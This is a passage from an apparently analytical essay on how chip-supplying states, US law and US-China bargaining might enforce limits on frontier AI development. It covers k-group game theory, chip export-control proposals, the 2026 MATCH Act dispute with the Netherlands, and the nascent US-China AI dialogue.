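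The president can still veto any bill, and Democrats are far from the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects this to favour light rules. He writes for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, but his reasoning doesn't depend on opposing the bills. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer was more hopeful. He predicted that a bill on frontier models would pass in early 2027 and thought the president might sign it. Mandatory testing would be a modest start, and would limit AI companies only if a failed test stopped them from training or using the model. A stricter law may have to wait for the 2028 presidential election.

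If Congress did bind American developers, they would probably become more supportive of enforcement abroad, because companies under strict rules at home have good reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors. The State Department made a similar argument during the 1987 ozone talks.

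## Could a coalition of chip-supplying states act without a treaty?

The United States alone cannot easily limit AI development abroad, because foreign companies make most of the world's advanced AI chips and the machines that print them. The most likely enforcer is therefore the chokepoint coalition, whose core members are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

### A few states in place of a hegemon

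Snidal thought hegemonic stability theory had overlooked groups of about this size. A declining hegemon usually has two or three large states close behind it. Each has a big enough stake to want the good, and the group is small enough for its members to notice if one stops contributing. They may therefore be able to supply the good together.

Such a set is a k-group, where k is the smallest number of members that can gain by supplying the good while all the others free-ride. Suppose there are twelve equal states. A state that holds back its AI developers loses 7 and gives every state, including itself, a safety benefit worth 2.

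| States holding back | Net gain to each of them | Gain to each free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | +1 | 8 |
| 5 | +3 | 10 |
| 12 | +17 | No free-riders |

Here k is 4. No state would hold back alone, but any four gain by holding back together. The other eight free-ride and gain far more.

A group of exactly four can also hold together. If one member leaves, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop, and the deserter gets nothing instead of 1. A fifth member is harder to keep, because the other four would still gain by continuing without it, so it would get 8 by leaving and only 3 by staying. The group may therefore stay at four even though all twelve states would be much better off if everyone joined.

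A k-group can also supply more of a good than a hegemon would. In the telescope example, W refused to pay $20 billion for the extension because its share of the benefit was only $16 billion. W and X together would receive $26 billion in benefits, so they could split the cost and both gain. This helps explain Snidal's surprising claim that a hegemon's decline can leave everyone better off. Once W can no longer pay for the telescope alone, it has to bargain with X, and together they have reason to buy more.

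### Depth against breadth

Stone and colleagues modeled which states a leader would want in such a group. In each period, the leader picks a coalition and demands the same level of effort, a, from every member. A member of size w produces w × a^b of the public good at a cost of a^c, where b is less than 1 and c is more than 1. Each increase in effort therefore adds less output and more cost than the last, and a large state produces more than a small one with the same effort. If a member cheats, the whole coalition stops producing for a while as punishment.

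Two conditions limit what the leader can demand. Each member must do better by contributing than by free-riding for one period and then being punished. The leader must also be willing to carry out the punishment rather than expel the cheating member and continue with the rest. Small states make both conditions hard to meet, because their contributions achieve little for the effort involved and because a threat to shut everything down over so small a loss is not credible.

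One of their worked examples has a leader of size 0.86 and five other states, of sizes 0.02, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.85.

| Coalition | Effort demanded | Total supplied | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 13.89 | 23.79 | 7.955 |
| Without the smallest | 14.98 | 25.12 | 7.958 |
| Without the two smallest | 12.53 | 20.49 | 6.263 |

Dropping the smallest state, which has 1 per cent of the five states' combined size, lets the leader demand 8 per cent more effort from the rest. Every state, including the one left out, then gets about 6 per cent more of the good. If the leader also drops the next smallest state, the coalition loses more than it gains.

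In simulations of thousands of such worlds, more powerful leaders demanded more from fewer states. In worlds with many small states, increasing the leader's size from 0.65 to 1 raised the effort demanded from 1.80 to 2.86 and shrank the coalition from 44 to 32 per cent of the other states' combined size. Foreign aid followed a similar pattern. The United States gave nearly all of it in the early Cold War, and could credibly make its contributions depend on its allies' contributions only after their economies had grown large relative to its own.

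A very strong leader can get around this weakness by excluding non-contributors from the benefit, if this doesn't take too many resources, or by funding an institution that detects cheating sooner. Nobody can be excluded from safety against an AI catastrophe, so the model implies that a coalition for AI restraint should invest in inspectors. It also favours strict limits among a few capable states over weak limits among many. However, the model describes the chip supply poorly, because it assumes that contributions add together and that the coalition can therefore lose a small member without much harm.

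### Inputs that need each other

Economists call inputs complements when each is more useful with the others. In the extreme case, a product needs all of them. Suppose that five states each make one indispensable part of a chip and agree not to supply a certain buyer, and that each government independently has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its word. The buyer gets chips only if all five break the agreement, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five states made the same part instead, a single defector could supply the buyer, so the probability that the agreement holds would fall to 0.8^5, or 33 per cent.

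The coalition faces the same arithmetic when it wants chips for itself. If each of five indispensable suppliers has an 80 per cent chance of accepting the terms on offer, the chance that all of them accept is again 33 per cent. Each has a veto, much like a firm whose absence would wreck a price agreement, and can demand a large share of the gains in return for its consent. If cooperation is worth 100 to the five together and each insists on 25, their demands total 125 and cannot all be met. Real governments do not decide independently of one another, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a coalition of this kind is strong against outsiders but easily broken by disagreement among its members.

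Some inputs to chipmaking have a single supplier, while others have several. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so a Dutch refusal is enough to keep them from China. But Nikon of Japan also makes some of the older lithography machines, and American and Japanese companies compete in much of the other equipment. For these goods, one government's refusal can shift the sale to another country's company, which gives each government a reason to watch the others.

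The members also hold vetoes over one another, since ASML needs its American light source and Nvidia's suppliers need ASML's machines. The United States could threaten to ruin ASML, but carrying out the threat would damage the American AI industry too.

### Go-it-alone power

A coalition that holds together can put great pressure on states outside it without making any threats. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber called this "go-it-alone power" in *Ruling the World* (2000). A few states set up an arrangement that benefits them whether or not others join. If it also leaves other states worse off, they may join even though they would have preferred it had never existed.

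| | Each founder | The outsider |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 10 | 10 |
| The founders go ahead without the outsider | 13 | 5 |
| The outsider joins | 14 | 8 |

The outsider started with 10 and joins because 8 is better than 5. It would prefer to go back, but the founders have no reason to let it. Gruber's examples include Mexico. He argued that its leaders would have preferred North American trade to stay as it was before the United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988. Once Canada had privileged access to the American market, Mexico risked losing exports and investment by staying out. So a long list of willing members doesn't prove that an arrangement has made all of them better off.

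Chip access could work the same way. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects states to join a chip agreement to keep their access to advanced chips "whether they initially agreed with it or not". He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent the terms. If the danger from AI is great enough, the added safety could still leave these states better off than before.

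Go-it-alone power is much weaker against China, because it depends on what the outsider still has to lose, and the United States has already cut China off from the best chips. The coalition would have to offer to restore some access to those chips in return for restraint.

### Three proposals

The most complete bargain is *Chips for Peace* (2024), proposed by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and stopping non-members from undercutting the rules. O'Keefe modelled the package on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under safeguards.

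Regulation would start with tests for dangerous capabilities, and models without those capabilities would be exempt. The richest AI powers would pay for the benefits, which could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity reserved for a country's use, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might take donated chips or model weights and then leave, so the benefits have to be generous but hard to keep after leaving. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

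Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement has a simpler rule. An international agency would check how each state regulated frontier training, and members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any state that failed. A state that later complied could buy them again. Belfield thinks this would work because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile, and because only the five core supplier states would have to take part. Many steps in the chip supply chain have 1 to 3 manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control.

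Belfield would build up to this in four phases. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. They would then hold owners responsible for missing chips and carry out random audits. Next they would require security features in the chips. They would wait until the last phase to withhold chips from states that refused the agency's oversight. Belfield admits that big improvements in algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for this plan, and both have advanced since he wrote.

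Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect physical controls to fail for much the same reason. They call export restrictions on compute "structurally transient" and add that open weights are already circulating. They want democracies to form what they call a supply chain coalition, which would get its power from buying rather than selling. Members would admit AI services to their markets only if they met verifiable safety standards, and cryptographic records would prove which version of a model had run.

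A market of this size would influence any company that wanted to sell there, but it would have little influence over military projects, models that companies used only in their own research, or open models that people had already downloaded. Catalini and colleagues also consider trying to slow automation futile, so their plan is more for certifying AI than for restraining it.

| Proposal | Members' duties | Reward | Penalty |
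|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, keep dangerous systems from outsiders | Chips, models and aid | Expulsion and loss of access |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Regulate frontier training, accept monitoring, track chips | Permission to import advanced chips in quantity | No such imports until the state complies |
| Supply chain coalition | Admit only AI services that meet safety standards | Access to members' markets | Barriers against uncertified services |

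### Which of them need formal agreements?

The Secure Chips Agreement would in effect be a treaty, since Belfield modelled it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and it relies on an agency with the right to inspect. Chips for Peace would need almost as much formal agreement. O'Keefe leaves regulation to national governments but wants a central body to issue standards, inspections by its experts, peer reviews among members, and a large budget. He also suggests formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful members, which the United States might find hardest to accept. The market coalition could begin with separate national laws, though its members would soon have to agree on whose certificates to recognise.

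Export controls need much less. CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both managed without a treaty. An informal arrangement is especially useful here because the coalition needs Taiwan, and none of the other four core members has formal diplomatic relations with it. Taiwan could adopt matching export rules immediately, but a treaty that included it would start a separate dispute with China over Taiwan's status.

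The coalition could deny chips to outsiders without a treaty, but it would struggle to limit its own members' AI without one. Exporters can see whether a competitor has shipped a machine, but not whether an American laboratory has started a forbidden training run. The other members would have to trust Washington unless they had a right to inspect. Inspections can take a long time to arrange. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, but according to Belfield its members agreed on the model for modern inspections only in the early 1970s.

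### Pax Silica

The closest thing to a formal coalition is Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, took part in the first summit but did not sign the declaration there.

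The Pax Silica declaration is meant to help friendly countries build more AI, faster, and it is not binding. Its signatories agree to rely less on suppliers that might put pressure on them, to cooperate on investment in minerals, energy, chips and data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. None of these commitments limits AI, so a signatory could train a system of any size and release it untested without breaking any of them.

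In Stone and colleagues' terms, it is broad and shallow, which makes it easy to join. Several members contribute money, energy or minerals rather than an indispensable part of the chip. It could become useful for AI restraint if members agreed to track chips through the supply chains they are building, since that is the first phase of Belfield's plan. But states that joined to get more computing power may not welcome a proposal to ration it.

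### The MATCH Act dispute

A bill in Congress has tested how far the coalition's members agree, even about China. Senators from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. Under the bill, the United States would press supplier countries to restrict both the export of chipmaking equipment to designated Chinese factories and the servicing of equipment already there, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026). Chen writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that has reason to play up the dispute, but other reports agree on the substance. The bill would extend American controls to European companies, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico.

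The bill covers deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the older kind of lithography machine that SMIC uses to make Huawei's AI processors. It would be unusually expensive for the Netherlands, because China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, although the company expected a share of around 20 per cent in 2026. It would also be unusually powerful, because the machines need repairs, spare parts and software updates. A ban on maintenance would therefore affect machines that Chinese factories already own, unlike a ban on new sales.

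The Dutch government objected early. In June, ministers made their second trip to Washington in a short time over the bill, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, came away irritated (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November, the government formally rejected the proposal and called its reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerdsma then told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

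The day before Sjoerdsma spoke, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government was working to prevent the bill's passage. He and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, also issued a joint declaration reaffirming their consultations on export controls. American pressure had given China a chance to court the European member the coalition most needed, though the Netherlands did not change sides.

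On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch in the dispute at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own stake, because ASML buys essential parts from two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination on an equal footing, and insisted that European controls worked and that there was "no leakage".

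His claim may well be true, but only in the narrow sense that companies are obeying European rules. Those rules have allowed ASML to sell China many of the machines that worry the bill's supporters. Washington and Brussels disagree more about how much to forbid than about enforcement.

France took a firm position but did not commit to retaliation. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said all EU instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively". The most powerful of them is the anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law that lets the EU restrict trade and investment with a country that puts economic pressure on a member. On 2 December President Macron, standing beside the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under such pressure. Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with the Americans at the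 G20 summit in Miami.

The Dutch parliament also wrote directly to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The argument has some merit, since ASML funds its research from sales revenue. Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress.

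The MATCH Act was not law on 5 December, but its chances had improved. In July, lawmakers had moved to add three measures on exports to China to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act was one of the measures under discussion. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the addition of three export-control bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders needed no further approvals and expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the final text will probably become law, but it was still uncertain how much of the MATCH Act it would keep.

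### Asking allies for a sacrifice

The dispute resembles the 1982 gas pipeline quarrel, in which Reagan had spared American farmers a similar sacrifice. Washington still lets Nvidia sell China the H200, case by case, while Congress considers stopping ASML from repairing older machines. The AI Overwatch Act, the main one of the three bills, would remove part of this inconsistency by forbidding sales to China of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, for at least 18 months. It would be easier to ask the Dutch for a sacrifice if an American company were making one too, although a ban on Blackwell chips alone would leave the H200 on sale.

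Scholars disagree about why a leader's own sacrifice helps. Lisa Martin argued that it shows allies the leader is serious. Stone and colleagues think a leader who badly wants a result does more to get it, even if nobody is watching. They point out that the United States found it easier to organise sanctions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when it imposed the costly grain embargo, than after the repression in Poland in 1981. If they are right, a small gesture meant to impress the Dutch would achieve little.

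Compensating the Netherlands might help more. It has about 3 per cent of the five core members' combined population but would bear a much larger share of the cost of the new controls, so it may lose even if the coalition as a whole gains. The other members could make up the difference, but none of the three proposals provides for this. O'Keefe directs benefits mainly to poorer states, while Belfield expects suppliers to take part because of shared fears and their alliance with Washington. Compensation would not, however, settle the Dutch complaint about sovereignty, which Dutch ministers have stressed at least as much as the lost sales.

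### A k-group for what?

The five core members already work as a k-group for one purpose. They keep the most advanced lithography machines from China, and each seems to think this is worth the lost sales, even though states that contribute nothing share any gain in security. The MATCH Act dispute shows that this agreement does not extend to older machines. The Dutch government would rather sell them, and Washington is considering forcing it to comply because persuasion has not worked.

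In theory, the same states could be a k-group for AI restraint. They have about 556 million people and a combined output of about $37 trillion a year. If limits cost them 5 per cent of that output each year for ten years, as in the earlier calculation for the United States, the total would be $18.5 trillion. If a life is valued at $10 million in every member state, a catastrophe that killed all their people would cost $5,560 trillion. To break even, the limits would have to lower the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for the United States alone.

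Compensating ASML for ten years of lost Chinese sales at the 2025 level would cost about €95 billion, well under 1 per cent of that total.

The calculation counts only the reduction in risk that remains after other countries react, and China can already make a limited number of AI chips without the coalition's help. It also treats the five states as a single actor, but most of the burden would fall on the United States, where most of the leading developers are, so the other four cannot form a k-group for restraint without it. In theory they could force it to take part, since a Dutch or Taiwanese embargo would soon deprive American laboratories of new chips. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American protection, the Netherlands is a NATO ally, and none of the four has shown any interest in trying.

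For now, the coalition is a k-group for denying China the best chips and the machines that make them, but not for restraining AI. A US law binding American developers would do more to change this than another country signing Pax Silica, because the other suppliers could then enforce a rule that the United States already followed.

Even then, the two aims would require different policies. A coalition for restraint should be willing to sell chips to China if China accepts inspections and keeps to the limits, since access to chips is the main thing the coalition can offer. A coalition for denial has no reason to make that offer. Many of the officials who built the present controls wanted to keep China behind regardless of how it used the chips, and they might see its compliance as a way of catching up.

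## Would other states accept limits enforced by a rival?

China would have to answer an American demand for AI limits before it knew what the United States would do next. If it held its developers back, American laboratories could get much further ahead in the meantime, and a United States strong enough to enforce the limits on China could also exempt itself from them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer a bargain to a race, but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep its part. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon counted such problems among the main reasons states fight when a settlement would have left both better off.

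A state that complies with AI limits may become weaker relative to the state that enforces them, so it has to judge the enforcer's intentions. A network of asteroid telescopes doesn't raise this difficulty, because it protects other states whatever the motives of the state that provides it, and they give up nothing by benefiting from it.

### Comply now, find out later

Suppose a dominant state demands that a rival limit its AI development. In the first period, the rival complies or refuses. If it refuses, both states race. If it complies, the dominant state decides in the second period whether to keep to the same limits or go ahead alone.

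| | Enforcer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival refuses and both race | −1 | −1 |
| The rival complies and the enforcer holds back | 4 | 4 |
| The rival complies and the enforcer goes ahead | 7 | −6 |

Let p be the probability the rival assigns to the enforcer holding back. The rival expects 4p − 6(1 − p) from complying and −1 from refusing, so it complies only if p exceeds one half. But once the rival has complied, the enforcer gets 7 by going ahead and only 4 by holding back. A rival that knows this will refuse, and both states will get −1 when each could have had 4.

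In practice the rival cannot see the enforcer's payoffs. An American government that feared its own laboratories' AI systems might prefer to hold back, but China would have to estimate the chance that it was dealing with such a government and that the next one would feel the same. Chinese officials probably remember that the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

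More generally, write S for the rival's gain if both hold back, D for its loss if the enforcer goes ahead alone, and R for its payoff from refusing. The rival complies if

p > (D + R) / (D + S)

An enforcer can try to change any of these. Sanctions that reduce the rival's payoff from refusing by 3 lower R to −4 and the required probability to 0.2. If they reduce it by more than 5, the rival doesn't need to trust the enforcer, because accepting the limits and being betrayed would still be better than refusing. Britain was in roughly that position with Brazil in 1850. The United States has no comparable penalty to use on China short of war.

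### Restraint or a longer lead?

Chinese officials can't learn much from American export controls about whether the American government fears an AI catastrophe or only wants to win. Either motive could lead it to deny China advanced chips, stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad and press allies to withhold chipmaking machines. Chinese officials therefore have to go by what American leaders say and whether American laboratories are under any limits themselves.

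On both counts, the evidence suggests that the United States is trying to win. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, claimed in April that without the machines covered by the MATCH Act "China can't make their own chips" (quoted in People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). His argument for the bill would apply however carefully China regulated its AI.

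Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the November rule on rented chips "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two countries' common understandings, according to People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. Beijing would probably have condemned any control. But a neutral observer would also struggle to see the rule as a plan for AI restraint, because it leaves American developers free to train whatever they like.

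The United States and China are suspicious of each other. China gives up little by calling for caution, so American officials can't easily tell whether it does so because it fears AI or because it wants to catch up.

### Ikenberry's answer

An enforcer can solve this problem by accepting a penalty for breaking its own word. With a penalty of 4, its payoff from going ahead would fall from 7 to 3, which is less than the 4 it would get by holding back. The rival could then safely comply, and the enforcer would gain from restricting itself, ending up with 4 instead of −1.

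In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a state that has just won a major war can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to build an international order that they will accept. In his account, the weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so the leading state reassures them by joining institutions that restrict how it uses its power. In return, the weaker states go along with an order that largely suits the leader. The leader then spends less on enforcement and, if the institutions last, keeps some of its advantages after its power declines.

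Ikenberry compared the settlements after 1815, 1919 and 1945. The 1945 settlement came closest to the bargain he described, with the United States tying itself to Western Europe and Japan through alliances and economic institutions. He thought democracies were better at binding themselves than other states, because foreign governments can follow their debates and lobby their officials. But democracy can also prevent a leading state from binding itself. In 1919 President Wilson helped design the League of Nations, and the Senate then kept the United States out of it.

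Randall Schweller, a realist critic, doubted in a 2001 review essay that institutions restrain a dominant state when it matters, since such a state can ignore rules that become inconvenient. The argument is also hard to apply to China. America's post-war institutions reassured its allies, who needed its protection and mostly shared its fear of the Soviet Union, but they didn't reassure the Soviet Union itself, which is the closer parallel to China.

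Even where self-binding works, it requires the kind of agreement that hegemonic enforcement was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to write the rule that binds the hegemon, decide whether the hegemon has broken it, and give other states some say in changing it. A government attracted to enforcing limits alone because treaties are slow would end up negotiating something very like a treaty. Its one remaining advantage would be that it could make the first offer and accept the first limits without waiting for everyone else.

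### Limits that others can check

An American law restricting American AI laboratories would make other states more confident in American restraint, even if foreigners could not inspect the laboratories, because a government that only wanted to win the AI race would be unlikely to pass one. Employees, journalists and competitors would probably expose some violations. But Congress could repeal the law, and China would still worry about a secret government project.

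Verification would help more. Suppose China could discover a breach early enough to restart its own work, so that it lost 2 from betrayal instead of 6. The probability it required would fall from one half to one sixth. China could accept the limits without trusting the United States much more than it does now, because it would lose less if that trust were misplaced. This works only if China still has time to respond after it discovers a breach. If a few months' head start were decisive, even prompt discovery might come too late.

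A state can invite inspection without signing a treaty. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States to do the same. The following year it let scientists working with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake monitors near its main test site. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The episode showed that a superpower could make its restraint visible to a rival at short notice, but that this did not ensure that the rival would do the same.

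The United States could seek China's consent to AI limits by restricting its own laboratories and letting foreign experts verify the restrictions. American companies would object to exposing their trade secrets, and Congress would object to exposing military ones. To win China's consent, the US government would have to accept some of that exposure or let a third party that both countries trusted do the checking.

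### Reducing dependence on the hegemon

States that reject the enforcer's demands can make themselves harder to coerce. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model, which earlier gave a reason for a hegemon to use its power sparingly, describes how they do so.

In the model, governments first choose policies that affect how heavily their companies rely on the hegemon's goods. The hegemon then makes demands and threatens to cut off any company that refuses. It can demand no more than the difference between what its goods are worth to the company and what the next-best supplier offers. So a government that improves the alternative, for instance by subsidising a domestic industry, reduces what the hegemon can extract later.

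Suppose American chips and cloud services are worth 100 to a country, and its best alternative is worth 60. Washington can demand concessions worth up to 40. If the country first spends 15 to raise the value of its alternative to 85, Washington can demand only 15.

| What the country expects | Does it build an alternative? | Country's net benefit | Concessions to the hegemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hegemon will demand all it can | Yes | 70 | 15 |
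| The hegemon will stop at 25 | No | 75 | 25 |

If the country expects the hegemon to demand the full 40, it builds an alternative, because without one it would keep only 60. A hegemon that could credibly promise to take only 25 would therefore collect more than one expected to take 40. But once the country has decided not to build, the hegemon could break its promise and take 40. The hegemon's strength makes the promise hard to believe, as it does for promises about AI limits.

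Countries also affect one another's choices. When several of them buy from a new supplier, that supplier grows and its products usually improve, while the hegemon's network becomes less valuable to those who stay. If this cut the country's cost of building an alternative from 15 to 5, the country would keep 80 by building one, and the hegemon would have to settle for less than 20 to retain it as a customer. Clayton and his co-authors find that governments acting separately can break up the world economy more than is good for them as a group.

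China is already well into this process. It has ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence, though Bessent thought China's industry was probably still many years behind, AsiaOne reports. The June 2026 order to Anthropic gave other countries a reason to look for alternatives too.

Under this model, withholding chips is also a limited way to enforce AI restraint in particular. A country that values access to chips at 40 more than the alternative might accept a minor condition to keep it. But the growth and military strength it would lose by giving up frontier AI could easily be worth more than 40, and then no threat to withhold chips would be enough.

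### China's counter-leverage

A target can also threaten the hegemon in return. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, electric motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment. In 2025 it restricted their export in response to American tariffs, which reduced supplies to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

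That October, China announced much wider rules, its version of the foreign direct product rule. They would have required licences even for some foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the new rules for a year. The United States in turn suspended a rule that had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

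So the threat won a concession on export controls themselves, which complaints about their unfairness had not done. But the United States tightened the controls again in November 2026, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the dispute over rare earths was still unresolved after the leaders met that month.

Other states can also find substitutes for what China supplies. After a dispute in 2010 interrupted its rare-earth supplies from China, Japan invested in other sources and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60. But new refineries take years to build, so for now the United States and China can each do the other serious harm, and neither can impose AI limits without considering how the other would respond.

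China has also prepared legal measures. People's Daily Online reports that regulations the State Council issued on 7 April 2026 allow countermeasures against foreign laws that unlawfully extend to China's affairs. A company that obeys an American export rule could therefore be punished in China. Large exporters used to have one market they could not do without, as Toshiba did in 1987, but many now have two.

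### Threats to disable a project

A state that could neither match a rival's AI nor stop it by economic means might try to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would disable any rival project that was close to producing AI capable of dominating it, covertly if possible and by open attack if necessary. They expected fear of this to deter states from trying for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already roughly described relations between the great powers.

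If they are right, a lone enforcer is much less free to exempt itself than in the two-period example. China could accept limits with less fear, because it could still sabotage American laboratories if they went ahead. This ability lowers D in the formula, as verification does.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors would have states attack to prevent a rival from acquiring a capability. This is closer to preventive war and could lead to it.

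Their criticism is persuasive. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has defined the stage at which an AI project would justify sabotage, and a government could easily misjudge how close a rival was. A developer might also recover quickly, especially if it kept copies of its models elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may make leaders more cautious, but it is a dangerous substitute for letting each side see what the other is doing.

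### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have hardly discussed limits. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two official accounts and concludes that the governments meant different things by it. The American account stressed practical deals, while the Chinese account stressed a doctrine.

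The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterwards both governments announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for it.

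The incident channel could be useful because neither government can otherwise count on hearing about an accident in the other's laboratories. Yet *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

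Bessent set out somewhat larger aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same paper also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

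Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips. The two sides have described the results differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Humans must be involved in any major military action | No agreed rule mentioned |
| Human control in general | Part of the planned exchange on testing | Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control |
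| Guardrails | Trump favoured a minimum, which the leaders did not define | Xi urged more coordination against safety risks |
| Advanced chips | The controls stay, and the H200 remains the best chip China can buy | The new rule is economic coercion |

The Chinese column draws on the foreign ministry's comments and on Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which presents the remarks on AI as Xi's own proposals. The source for the military understanding is Bessent's interview the next day. The understanding would go further than President Biden and Xi did in November 2024, when they affirmed human control only over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how it would work.

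Trump's mention of guardrails was a small change from September, but BigGo Finance reports that he rejected strong regulation of AI on the same day. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes unusual warmth between the leaders but no resolution of the disputes over chips and export controls. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

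While in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also joined President Putin in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. The declaration promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three announced no timetable and no arms-control talks. These governments easily agree on a principle, even about weapons they have feared for decades. The dialogue on AI has not yet required either side to stop doing anything.

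### One enforcer or two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would put the United States and China jointly in charge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI much more capable than humans at all intellectual tasks until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

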